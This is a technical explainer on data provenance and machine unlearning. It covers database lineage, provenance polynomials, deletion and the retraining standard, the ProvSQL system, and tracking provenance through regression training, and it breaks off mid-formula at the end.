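# Formal data provenance and the tracing and revoking of what AI systems know

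## What it means to trace and revoke what an AI system knows

Data provenance, often called lineage, is a record of which inputs an output depends on and how a computation combined them. Database researchers developed it to trace a search result back to the stored entries behind it and to work out what changes when one of those entries is removed. Revocation means withdrawing a record so that the system behaves as if it had never had it, which takes more than deleting the record. Both ideas are harder to apply to an AI system, because its answer may draw on a document it has just looked up, data it absorbed in training, or both.

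In 2015, Cao and Yang brought the two ideas together in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They used "lineage" for everything that derives from a piece of raw data, including backup copies, statistics, models, and the predictions those models make. They wanted systems to track this lineage through machine learning, show it to users and undo it on request, so that "all future operations run as if the data had never existed". In one of their examples, a member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the television show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show then kept arriving on the lab member's phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

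### Databases, trained models and document stores

A database holds records, often as rows in a table. An employee table might have one row per person, with columns for name, employer and city. A query is a precise request, such as "list everyone who works for Harlow Foods", which the database software answers using the rows present at that moment. To follow rows through the computation, researchers give each one a unique symbol called a provenance token. *Data Provenance Aggregation and Structural Descriptors for Query-Template Identification* (2026) uses a running example in which every customer and every order has such a token. The output can then include either a list of the tokens that contributed to it or a fuller account of which tokens were used together. Provenance polynomials write this account as algebra.

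A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In a language model, the function takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which starts from roughly random weights, runs the model on a batch of examples and measures the error. The training program then calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the error rises or falls as that weight changes. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error (new weight = old weight − step size × slope) and repeats the process with new batches a very large number of times. Every example contributes a little to the final weights, and no weight comes from a single example alone. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from these weights, without being given a document.

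Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model a document store. A search component fetches passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method with a store of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. To test how much the answers depend on the store, they asked the system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, first with the 2016 Wikipedia in the store and then with the 2018 edition. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders when it had the matching edition, but 12% and 4% when it had the other one. The model's weights stayed the same, so the change of documents alone produced the difference.

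That is good evidence that an operator can replace much of what a RAG system knows, though it doesn't show that the operator can replace all of it. On a separate set of general questions, the same system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, and the rest from the weights.

Today's assistants can store information in more places. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches, long-term memories of past conversations and the state of connected tools. Any of these can keep a copy, or put the information back after an operator has updated the model.

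### Attribution, deletion and oversight

People ask three things of provenance in AI. The first is attribution, which means identifying the data behind a given output. A publisher may want it for credit or licence fees, and an engineer may want it to find the source of a mistake. Attribution can mean finding where a claim came from or measuring how much a passage raised the probability that the model would make the claim, and a good answer to one question can be a poor answer to the other. In tests on six models, *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that the drop in probability after removing a passage was a weak guide to whether the claim had come from that passage, with scores from 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

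Deletion is the demand to take particular data out. The best-known reason for it is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a live debate over whether that right covers models as well as files. Security is another reason. Cao and Yang point out that if an attacker has slipped false examples into a malware detector's training data, the operator needs to remove them and restore the detector's accuracy.

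Oversight requires that an outsider, such as a regulator, a court or the person the data describes, be able to check the other two. The main obstacle is lack of access. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance work on language models, notes that developers often conceal their training data. Even a flawless log of every source would do little for an outsider who cannot read it or cannot tell whether it is complete.

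### The record, its effect and the fact it states

Suppose Dana Reyes works for Harlow Foods, and an AI assistant has access to three documents that record this fact: a staff newsletter, a conference programme and an article in the local paper. Reyes asks the operator to remove the newsletter, but it is not obvious what would count as removing it.

The operator could remove the *record* by deleting the newsletter from the document store. This is easy to do and fairly easy to check, but it doesn't remove anything the system has already derived from the newsletter, such as a cached summary, a note in the assistant's long-term memory, or a trace in the weights if the developer also trained on it. The lab member with the unwanted *Jeopardy!* news had removed only the record.

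Removing the *effect* means that the assistant behaves as it would have if the newsletter had never been there. The operator now has to deal with the summary, the memory and the weights too. An assistant that passes this test will still name Harlow Foods when someone asks where Reyes works, as it would have without the newsletter, because the programme and the article both say so. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a training set of shapes from which someone withdraws two circles and a star. A model trained without the withdrawn shapes still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain.

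To remove the *fact*, the operator must ensure that the assistant cannot tell anyone where Reyes works. This requires deleting all three documents, and even that may not be enough, since other data may imply the answer. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, give an example with a staff table of five people. The operator deletes the salary band of one person, a level-4 software engineer on the advertising team. The other two level-4 engineers on that team are both in band B4, so any reader can infer the missing band. The operator could delete more cells to block the inference, but that makes the table less useful, and the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the value.

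Trained models raise the same difficulty, with less information available to resolve it. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may produce a particular phone number even though its training data no longer contains it, because the model has learned the general pattern of phone numbers. They also ask what removing "Spiderman" from an image model would involve. Copyrighted pictures of the character would presumably be removed, but it is harder to decide whether to remove photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

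Much of what researchers have published as removal only stops the model from answering, which Bogen and colleagues call suppression. Further training can do this, as can a filter between the model and the user. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) explain in *Position* why a failure to answer is poor evidence of removal. If a developer trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission, then blocks it from answering those exact problems, the model keeps any general improvement in mathematics it gained from the solutions. In the Reyes case, if the goal is to undo the effect of the newsletter, a refusal is further from that goal than an answer, because an assistant that had never had the newsletter would name her employer.

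### The retraining standard

That comparison with a system that never had the data is the usual test of whether an effect has gone. For trained models, the test is the retraining standard, which requires that after a deletion the model match one trained from scratch without the deleted data. Yoon and colleagues informally describe the aim as removing the data's influence "as if the model had never seen it". Two training runs on identical data give slightly different weights, because the starting point and the order of examples are random. The standard therefore compares the distribution of models produced by deletion with the distribution produced by retraining. Formal definitions of unlearning specify how close the two must be.

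Researchers disagree on what to call this. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for it, while Triantafillou and colleagues call it "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both groups think the two aims need separate tests.

Bogen and colleagues are more sceptical, and put the field's phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks. They point out that somebody has to decide which records to leave out before retraining can start, and that the retrained model may still produce the unwanted output. Both points are correct. They are reasons not to expect that meeting the standard will remove a fact, but they do not count against using it to test whether a given record still has an effect.

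A database meets its version of the standard with almost no extra work. After a deletion, a query should return the same answer as it would from a database that never held the record. The software computes each answer from the rows present at the time, so the operator only has to delete the row and run the query again. Most exceptions need only routine clean-up. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, can leave the bytes of a deleted row on disk until a clean-up process runs, and Chakraborty and colleagues add that saved query results, caches and logs may preserve old values. An operator who knows where these leftovers are can erase them or recompute them from the remaining rows.

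They also count learned models among the leftovers, but the easy method doesn't work for them. A model's answer comes from its weights, which are the result of a long series of adjustments, each dependent on the ones before. Suppose the newsletter entered training at step 1,000. Without it, the weights after that step would have been slightly different, so the slopes at step 1,001 would have been different too, and so on to the end of training. Subtracting the newsletter's own adjustment would leave these later changes in place. The dependable remedy is to train again from the beginning. Bogen and colleagues describe the expense as often prohibitive for today's very large models, and many thousands of people might each ask for a deletion.

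Some learning methods can remove a data point's influence without retraining from scratch. If you have kept the total and the head count behind an average height, you can remove one person by subtracting their height from the total and one from the count. Cao and Yang showed that several learning methods depend on their data only through a small number of such sums. One of their test systems was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining it to remove one bad sample took more than a day, while updating the sums took less than a second. Gradient descent on a neural network can't be reduced to a few fixed sums, because the gradient at each step depends on the current weights.

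### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about tracing and revoking data rest on four kinds of evidence. One is mathematical proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions. A proof can show that a deletion method will give the same result as recomputing from the remaining records, for any set of records and any choice of what to delete, including combinations nobody has tried. The guarantee no longer holds when a real system departs from the assumptions. Bogen and colleagues note that this happens in practice, and that a method may still work reasonably well without the guarantee, but then only tests can show that it does.

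Controlled experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Lewis and colleagues did with the two editions of Wikipedia. For trained models, the most informative design is to train a second model without the data and compare the two. This can show cause and effect for the model, data and questions used in the experiment. It requires at least one extra training run, so it is more practical for small models. Xu and colleagues list six things worth measuring: whether the target's influence has fallen, whether unrelated information is intact, whether the model is still useful, whether the removal withstands attempts to recover the data, whether it lasts through later updates, and whether the tests covered every place the data could be. A removal can do well on the first measure and badly on any of the others.

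Deployed systems have caches, memories and updates that a laboratory model lacks, so observing them is the only way to learn what happens to a deletion request in ordinary use. But an outside observer seldom has a copy of the model retrained without the deleted data to compare against, and often doesn't know what the system was trained on. The *Jeopardy!* anecdote, which is evidence from outside, shows that a record's effect lasted after the record was gone, but not where in Google's systems that effect was stored.

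Legal cases show what an authority has required or what the parties have agreed to, not what has happened inside a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The proposed order required the company to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to narrower terms with a group of authors. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a notice from the authors' lawyers, Anthropic agreed to destroy the book files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The agreement also contains Anthropic's certification that it did not use those books in its commercial models.

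## What database theory proves about provenance and deletion

Some AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned by making assumptions and drawing conclusions from them. When an assumption turned out to be false, the program had to give up the conclusions that rested on it, directly or through other conclusions, and keep the rest. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 did this by storing justifications. A justification for a belief is a list of other beliefs from which it follows. The system marked a belief "in" while at least one of its justifications held and "out" when none did. When the program dropped an assumption, the system followed the justifications forward and re-marked the beliefs that depended on it.

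Each justification covers a single step of reasoning. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) gave each belief a label listing the smallest sets of starting assumptions from which the program could derive it, so the steps didn't have to be retraced every time. In one example, the program can derive x + y = 1 from assumptions A and B, or from B, C and D. It can derive x = 1 from A and C, or from D and E. The program then concludes that y = 0, which requires both equations, so the system merges each set in one label with each set in the other. This gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system drops {A, B, C, D} because A, B and C are already enough, and {A, B, D, E} because it has already found that A, B and E contradict each other. This leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} in the label for y = 0. If the program later gives up A, the label shows that y = 0 still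 follows from B, C, D and E.

Dropping an assumption takes little computation, but withdrawing a justification can take a lot. De Kleer counted a withdrawal as correct only if the labels end up "as if the removed justification never existed", and added that few systems managed this. The retraining standard for models is the same idea. Withdrawal is difficult when the justification helped to prove that some assumptions conflict, because the system must then restore the sets of assumptions it discarded due to that conflict, and any label might change. De Kleer advised attaching an extra assumption in advance to each justification that someone may want to withdraw, so that the program can drop the assumption instead.

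### Lineage and witnesses

Databases raise the same problem, with records in place of assumptions and queries in place of reasoning. Take a database with four records, each with its own provenance token:

| Token | Record |
|---|---|
| a | Ana works at Acme |
| b | Ana works at Beta |
| c | Acme is in Rome |
| d | Beta is in Rome |

The query is "in which cities does Ana work?" The database matches a with c, because both mention Acme, and b with d, because both mention Beta. Both matches give the answer Rome.

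The simplest record of where this answer came from is its lineage, used here in the narrow sense of the set of all input records that contributed to it. In their survey *Provenance in Databases*, Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) trace this definition to Cui and colleagues. The lineage of Rome is {a, b, c, d}.

That set is useful for finding records to inspect, but it doesn't determine whether an answer remains after a deletion. The query "in which cities do two of Ana's employers have offices?" also returns Rome, with the same lineage {a, b, c, d}. If the operator deletes a, Rome remains an answer to the original query, because Ana still works at Beta, but is no longer an answer to the new one. Since the same lineage and deletion lead to different outcomes, no method that uses only the lineage can predict both.

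*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced a finer record called why-provenance, which is built from witnesses. A witness is a set of records sufficient to produce the answer. In the original query, {a, c} and {b, d} are both witnesses for Rome. The set {a, b, c} is also a witness, but not a minimal one, since a and c suffice without b. As Cheney and colleagues explain, the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database, because adding irrelevant records to a witness gives another witness. Why-provenance therefore keeps a much smaller collection of witnesses, which the software can calculate from the query. Every witness contains a member of that collection.

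Minimal witnesses are enough to decide any deletion for a query of this kind. The answer survives if at least one minimal witness is still complete:

| Records deleted | What is left of the lineage | Complete minimal witnesses | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {b, c, d} | {b, d} | Rome |
| a and c | {b, d} | {b, d} | Rome |
| a and d | {b, c} | none | none |

The same 2001 paper defined where-provenance, which identifies the stored value that the database copied to produce an output value. The word "Rome" comes from the city entries in c and d. Where-provenance is close to what people expect from a citation, but it leaves out a and b, even though deleting those two records would remove the answer. A correct record of where the words came from can therefore omit data the answer depends on.

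### Provenance polynomials

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) replaced sets of records with polynomials, so the label on Rome becomes ac + bd. Multiplication means the query used two records together, and addition means either combination is enough to produce the result. Green and colleagues were working on ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between independently run databases. They wanted to decide which shared data to trust, and to carry deletions from one database to the next.

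The labels can come from any commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition, a multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey these laws:

- Addition can be done in any order and grouping, and x + 0 = x.
- Multiplication can be done in any order and grouping, and x · 1 = x.
- Multiplication distributes over addition: x · (y + z) = x · y + x · z.
- Multiplying by zero gives zero: x · 0 = 0.

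These are the laws of whole-number arithmetic, without subtraction or division. Green and colleagues chose them because database software routinely rearranges a query to make it faster, for instance by matching tables in a different order, and the labels should stay the same. The researchers listed the standard rearrangements and proved that all of them preserve the labels if, and only if, the labels form a commutative semiring.

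A query is a sequence of basic operations, and each one has a rule for calculating the labels of its output:

| Operation | What it does | Label on an output row |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Combines the rows of two tables | Sum of the row's labels in the two tables |
| Projection | Keeps some columns and merges rows that become identical | Sum of the labels of the merged rows |
| Join | Matches rows that agree on their shared columns | Product of the labels of the two matched rows |
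| Selection | Keeps rows that meet a condition | Label × 1 if the row qualifies, label × 0 if not |

A row that is absent from a table has the label 0. Queries built from these operations and column renaming are called positive. They are monotone, so adding records never removes an answer.

For the Ana query, the join produces the rows (Ana, Acme, Rome), with label a · c, and (Ana, Beta, Rome), with label b · d. Selection keeps both rows because both are about Ana. Projection keeps only the city, so the two rows become identical and merge into one, whose label is the sum a · c + b · d.

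Deleting a means setting it to zero. The label becomes 0 · c + bd = bd, so Rome remains but now depends on both b and d. Setting both a and d to zero gives 0 · c + b · 0 = 0, so Rome is removed.

Polynomials contain more detail than witnesses. In an example from Green and colleagues, one answer has the label 2r² + rs and another has 2s² + rs. The first label means that the query can derive its answer in three ways, two using record r twice and one using r and s together. Both answers have the lineage {r, s}, but deleting r removes only the first answer.

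Some of this extra detail depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues compare a query that copies a table with one that also checks that some row has the same first entry. Every row matches itself, so both queries always return the same rows. For one row, the first query gives the label t and the second gives t² + tt′, where t′ is the token of another row with the same first entry. Setting t to zero removes the row under either formula, and setting t′ to zero leaves it, so both formulas give the same result for deletion. But if they were used to divide credit between records, t′ would get a share under the second formula and none under the first. Minimal witnesses don't have this problem, because equivalent queries always have the same ones.

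### Why one polynomial serves many purposes

The central theorem concerns changes of label. A semiring homomorphism is a translation h from one set of labels to another that preserves the arithmetic: h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y), h(x · y) = h(x) · h(y), h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Green and colleagues proved that for any such translation, any positive query q and any labelled database R,

h(q(R)) = q(h(R)).

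If a homomorphism translates the labels, translating them before running a positive query gives the same result as translating them afterwards. Database theory also proves the converse, that only homomorphisms have this property for every positive query.

The proof checks one operation at a time. Union and projection only add labels, and h preserves sums. Join only multiplies them, and h preserves products. Selection multiplies labels by 0 or 1, and h maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. So if the equation holds for an operation's inputs, it also holds for the output, and since a query consists of finitely many operations, it holds for the whole query. For the converse, suppose h fails to preserve some sum x + y. If two tables contain the same row, labelled x in one and y in the other, then the result of their union depends on whether we apply h before or after the query.

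Polynomials are the most general labels of this kind. Given a value for each token, every polynomial can be evaluated by arithmetic, and this evaluation is a homomorphism. Software can therefore run the query once with tokens as labels, store the polynomials and fill in the values later.

Deletion is a special case in which the deleted records' tokens become 0 and the others stay the same. By the theorem, the resulting label is exactly the one the query would have produced on a database that never held those records, and it can be computed without running the query again. This is the database version of the retraining standard, and it is proved for every positive query and every combination of deletions.

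Other choices of value answer other questions. Suciu (2026), in *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations*, a university lecture, gives rules for confidence scores and security clearances as well as for trust. Applied to ac + bd, they work like this:

| Question | Values | "+" means | "·" means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we rely on Rome if we distrust a? | a = no; b, c, d = yes | or | and | Yes |
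| How many derivations are there if the table lists a twice? | a = 2; b, c, d = 1 | add | multiply | 3 |
| How confident are we in Rome? | a, b = 0.9; c = 0.8; d = 0.6 | take the larger | multiply | 0.72 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | a = secret; b, c, d = public | take the lower | take the higher | Public |

If each record has some chance of being correct, putting those chances into the polynomial can give the wrong probability, because a record that appears in several products is counted as if it were several independent records. Software has to compute the probability that the whole formula is true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula.

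The theorem also makes provenance compositional. Suppose the operator saves the result "Ana works in Rome" with its label ac + bd, and a later query joins it with a record e, "Rome is in Italy". The label on "Ana works in Italy" is (ac + bd) · e, which the software can calculate from the saved label without going back to the four original records. Deleting record a then carries through both queries. This works for a chain of any length if every step is a positive query and every input record has a token. If someone enters a row by hand without a token, the formulas will be wrong for any result that depends on it.

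### Difference, aggregates and recursion

Many useful queries are not positive. Add a record f, "today is a public holiday in Rome", and ask for the cities where Ana works that have no holiday today. While f is present, the query returns nothing. If the operator deletes f, Rome appears. A deletion has added an answer, which can't happen with a monotone query. (Whether language models behave monotonically when they are given documents is a question for experiment.)

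Doyle's system already allowed for this, with justifications of the form "believe this unless there is evidence against it". For databases, Geerts and Poggi introduced the monus operation, written ⊖, in 2010. With true-or-false labels, x ⊖ y means "x and not y". Rome gets the label (ac + bd) ⊖ f, which is false while f is present and becomes true when f is deleted. The software therefore has to keep a label for a row that isn't currently an answer.

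Ordinary polynomials can't represent this. Subtracting f from ac + bd as far as possible changes nothing, because the formula contains no f to cancel, so the dependence on f is lost. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a provenance system that avoids this by keeping ⊖ in the formula as a symbol and evaluating it only after someone has supplied values for the tokens.

Aggregates such as totals and counts pose a different problem, because a deletion usually changes the answer's value instead of removing the answer. If Ana earns 30 at Acme and 20 at Beta, the total is 50, and a formula that lists only the contributing records can't give the new total after a deletion. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen proposed in 2011 to keep each number paired with its record's token, so that the total becomes 30∗a + 20∗b. Deleting the Acme record then means setting a to zero, which gives 20.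 This works for sums, counts, minimums and maximums, because software can compute each of them on separate parts of the data and combine the results. Researchers have similarly paired tokens with matrices to track provenance through the training of regression models.

With this pairing, the total over a million rows is no longer one number but an expression with a million terms. Queries in which a later step depends on the total, such as "list the cities where the company pays more than 500 in salaries", also pose an unsolved problem. Sen and colleagues have implemented queries that aggregate the results of other aggregates, but say the provenance of such queries still has no clear general definition.

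Recursive queries apply the same rule repeatedly. An example is "find every place you can reach by one or more flights", where the rule is that any two connecting trips make a longer trip. Suppose that one of the flights, s, is a sightseeing tour that takes off and lands at the same airport. You can take it once, twice or any number of times and still end up there. Green and colleagues work out the label for a case of this form:

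v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …

The coefficient 2 appears because the rule can build three laps in two ways, by adding one lap to a pair or a pair to one lap. The formula never ends, so the software can't write it out in full. Green and colleagues extended the theory to such infinite sums and proved a matching version of the theorem. They also gave algorithms for finding which answers have infinite formulas and for calculating any chosen coefficient.

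Deletion doesn't require the infinite formula, though, because the trip exists if s exists, regardless of extra laps. Green and colleagues also gave an algorithm that keeps a derivation only if it needs less than those already found. It always stops, and its result is enough to decide which answers survive a deletion. Recursion is therefore a fairly mild problem for deletion, although it is a serious one for counting derivations.

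### Choosing what to delete

So far the operator has known which records to delete and wanted to know the consequences. In the reverse problem, the operator starts from an answer that should disappear and chooses which records to delete. Anyone who wants to remove a fact from a system, rather than a particular record of it, faces this problem.

To remove Rome from Ana's answer, the operator has to delete at least one record from each of {a, c} and {b, d}. That leaves four minimal choices: a and b, a and d, c and b, or c and d. If the database also shows that Ben works at Acme and that Acme has a second office in Milan, deleting a would remove the answer that Ana works in Milan, and deleting c would remove the answer that Ben works in Rome. Every choice includes a or c, so every choice removes some other correct answer.

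With two witnesses, it is easy to compare the options by hand. But n separate witnesses of two records each give 2ⁿ minimal choices, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved in 2002 that it is NP-hard to decide whether an answer can be removed without losing any others, even for a query as simple as this one, which joins two tables and drops the column they share. There is probably no method that is fast in every case, because NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody knows such a method.

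That result concerns the worst case, and many real databases will be much easier. But it means that removing a fact isn't a routine calculation, even with good provenance. The polynomials show what each possible deletion would destroy, but somebody still has to search through the options and decide which losses are acceptable.

### What current systems can do

ProvSQL, the system that Sen and colleagues describe, adds provenance tracking to PostgreSQL. The operator chooses which tables to track, and ProvSQL gives each row in those tables a random identifier as its token. According to *Query rewriting* in the developers' documentation, before PostgreSQL plans how to run a query that uses a tracked table, ProvSQL rewrites the query to calculate provenance labels along with the answers. Sen and colleagues prove that these labels match the theory, and they link to versions of their proofs for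 Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

The formulas could become enormous if written out in full. ProvSQL stores them as a circuit, a network of additions, multiplications and other operations in which formulas can share parts. If a thousand answers depend on ac + bd, the circuit stores that expression only once. To answer a question about trust or deletion, ProvSQL assigns values to the tokens and works upwards through the circuit.

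Sen and colleagues measured the overhead of tracking on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, using a consumer computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Queries generally took about two to three times as long with tracking as without it, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the database grew. Some queries took almost four times as long. One occasionally ran with no overhead because the rewriting happened to produce a better PostgreSQL query plan. In the worst case, a query with eight aggregates over the largest table ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 gigabytes.

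An earlier system, ORCHESTRA, had a lower reported overhead than ProvSQL, at about 30% according to Gatterbauer's course slides, *Principles of scalable data management*. That figure comes from a different system and different work, so it is little evidence of whether ProvSQL could be faster. It is also hard to check now, since Sen and colleagues report that ORCHESTRA no longer compiles because some of the software it needs is no longer available online. They also found that several other provenance systems from the same period depend on obsolete versions of PostgreSQL.

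ProvSQL is limited more by the range of queries it supports than by its speed. It could run only 6 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark and a reasonable sample of the questions businesses ask, without modification. The other 16 use features, such as queries nested inside conditions or sorting by a total, that neither ProvSQL nor the two systems compared with it could track. ProvSQL also lacked support for recursive queries in SQL, the standard query language, although the theory for them dates from 2007. It displays an error for unsupported queries instead of returning incomplete provenance, which is the right behaviour for a tool used to guide deletions.

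ProvSQL tracked provenance for all 29 queries in the ProvSQL paper's benchmark on a 1-gigabyte database, while its nearest rival, GProM, which is also maintained, completed 18. The comparison somewhat favours ProvSQL, since 6 of the 29 are TPC-H queries chosen because ProvSQL could run them.

The circuit also makes more work for an operator who has to erase data. ProvSQL only adds to the circuit unless someone cleans it up, so the circuit can keep the identifiers of deleted rows and the structure of the formulas that used them. For totals, the circuit also encodes how the result was built from individual values. An operator who deletes Ana's salary from the table would therefore also need to check whether the provenance files contain it.

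## Provenance carried through the training of regression models

In the annotated total of Ana's salaries, 30∗a + 20∗b, each number is attached to its record's token. Training a simple model also consists largely of adding and multiplying numbers that come from records. If the tokens stay attached during training, every trained weight becomes a formula in the tokens. Setting a record's token to zero should then give the weight that training without that record would have produced.

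Regression models are the natural place to try carrying provenance through training, because they are far simpler than language models but developers often train them by gradient descent too. Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each feature of the house (such as its floor area or age) by a weight and adding the results. Logistic regression passes the same kind of weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get the probability of a category, such as "spam".

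### Tokens on matrices

Training software keeps its data in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers, here with one row per record. *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators* (Yan, Tannen and Ives, 2016) attaches tokens to matrices and carries the tokens through linear algebra, the arithmetic of adding and multiplying matrices. It builds on *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011), which introduced a way to pair numbers with tokens when computing totals.

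Take two records with one feature each, 1 in the record with token p and 2 in the record with token q. The column of features (1, 2) splits into one piece per record:

(1, 2) = p ∗ (1, 0) + q ∗ (0, 2)

Deleting the second record sets q to zero and leaves (1, 0). The row of zeros adds nothing to any later sum, so it has the same effect as a missing row.

Adding two annotated matrices keeps both terms side by side. Multiplying them multiplies the tokens and the matrices separately:

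(p ∗ A)(q ∗ B) = pq ∗ AB

The tokens obey the laws of a semiring, which has no subtraction, but the matrices contain ordinary numbers, which can be negative. A term such as −0.10pq therefore means pq ∗ (−0.10), with the minus sign on the number.

### A model with two records

A model that predicts y as wx, with a single weight w, shows how this works in training. The training data are x = 1, y = 1 (token p) and x = 2, y = 3 (token q). Training starts at w = 0 and takes two steps, each of which increases w by 0.1 times the sum of x(y − wx) over the records. Since y − wx is the prediction error, each record moves w in the direction that reduces the error on that record.

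At the first step w is zero, so the records contribute 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6:

w₁ = 0.1p + 0.6q

At the second step the errors depend on w₁, which already contains both tokens:

w₂ = w₁ + 0.1p(1 − w₁) + 0.2q(3 − 2w₁)
= 0.2p + 1.2q − (0.1p + 0.4q)(0.1p + 0.6q)
= 0.2p + 1.2q − 0.01p² − 0.10pq − 0.24q²

The exponents count how often training used a record along one path to the result. For deletion they make no difference, because a token will be either 0 or 1 and both numbers equal their own squares. Replacing p² with p and q² with q gives

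w = 0.19p + 0.96q − 0.10pq.

This formula covers every possible deletion, and the last two columns check it by actually retraining:

| Records kept | Formula | w after retraining, step 1 | w after retraining, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.19 + 0.96 − 0.10 = 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Only (1, 1) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Only (2, 3) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pq term belongs to both records jointly. It is negative because each record's push at step 1 reduces the other's error at step 2, which makes the other's push smaller. Deleting the first record lowers w from 1.05 to 0.96, an effect of 0.09. Deleting the second lowers it to 0.19, an effect of 0.86. These effects add up to 0.95 instead of 1.05 because each includes the whole joint term, so the sum counts it twice. A list with one influence score per record can't represent the joint term. Adding the two scores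 to predict the effect of deleting both records would give a remaining weight of 0.10, when the actual weight would be 0.

### PrIU's update rule

PrIU, a system that Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, introduced, applies the same idea to models with many weights. Its rule for one step of linear regression is

W(t+1) = [(1 − ηλ)I − (2η/B) Σ pᵢ² ∗ xᵢxᵢᵀ] W(t) + (2η/B) Σ pᵢ² ∗ xᵢyᵢ

W(t) is the annotated list of weights after t steps. Both sums run over the records in the current batch. Record i has features xᵢ, correct answer yᵢ and token pᵢ. The matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ contains the product of every pair of the record's features. B is the number of records in the batch, η sets the step size, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The tokens are squared because each product combines two pieces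 of the same record, both annotated with its token.

To delete records, PrIU sets their tokens to 0 and all the others to 1. The terms for deleted records vanish, and B becomes the number of records left in the batch. This gives the ordinary training rule applied to the remaining data.

During the original training, PrIU saves the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ for each batch instead of writing out the formula for the final weights. That formula would be enormous because each step can add one more record to a term. With 1,000 records in every batch, it could have about 167 million different terms after three steps, even without exponents. When someone deletes ten records from a batch of 10,000, PrIU subtracts their contributions from the saved sum, while retraining would have to process the other 9,990 again. PrIU still has to go through every step in order.

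With m features, each saved matrix has m² entries, and multiplying by it can take longer than processing the batch from scratch. PrIU therefore compresses each matrix, keeping only the few directions in which it has most of its effect. PrIU-opt, a faster version for data with few features, computes the combined result of many steps at once. Both shortcuts introduce small errors, which Wu and colleagues bound.

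### Convergence and the S-shaped curve

Ordinary gradient descent on these models converges, meaning that the weights settle down as training continues, provided the step size is small enough. Wu and colleagues proved that the annotated formulas need not converge under the same conditions. Training on the record (1, 1) alone shows how this can happen. With the step rule from the example above, the weight after 100 steps is

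10p − 49.5p² + 161.7p³ − …

With p = 1, these large numbers almost cancel and leave 0.99997, close to the correct weight of 1. But the individual terms keep growing. After 200 steps the formula begins 20p − 199p², although the weight has hardly changed.

Dropping the exponents solves the problem because all these terms merge into the single term 0.99997p. Wu and colleagues proved that the formulas converge in expectation (on average over the random choice of batches) if they ignore repeated use of a record. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) gives an example of what this simplification discards, in which 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz becomes 3xy + 5y + xz. The shorter formula no longer shows that some derivations used x or y twice.

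Logistic regression requires a further approximation. Each record's contribution to the weight update depends on the curve f(z) = 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of the record's features, multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on its category. Tokens can pass through additions and multiplications, but there is no rule for passing them through this curve. PrIU therefore divides the range from −20 to 20 into a million equal intervals and replaces the curve in each with a straight line, az + b, so that the update again contains only sums and products.

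The complication is that PrIU chooses a and b for each record during the original training, when all the data are present. After a deletion the weights are different, so a record may belong on another line. Wu and colleagues proved that the expected error in the weights is nevertheless at most of order

(d × h) + d² + h²,

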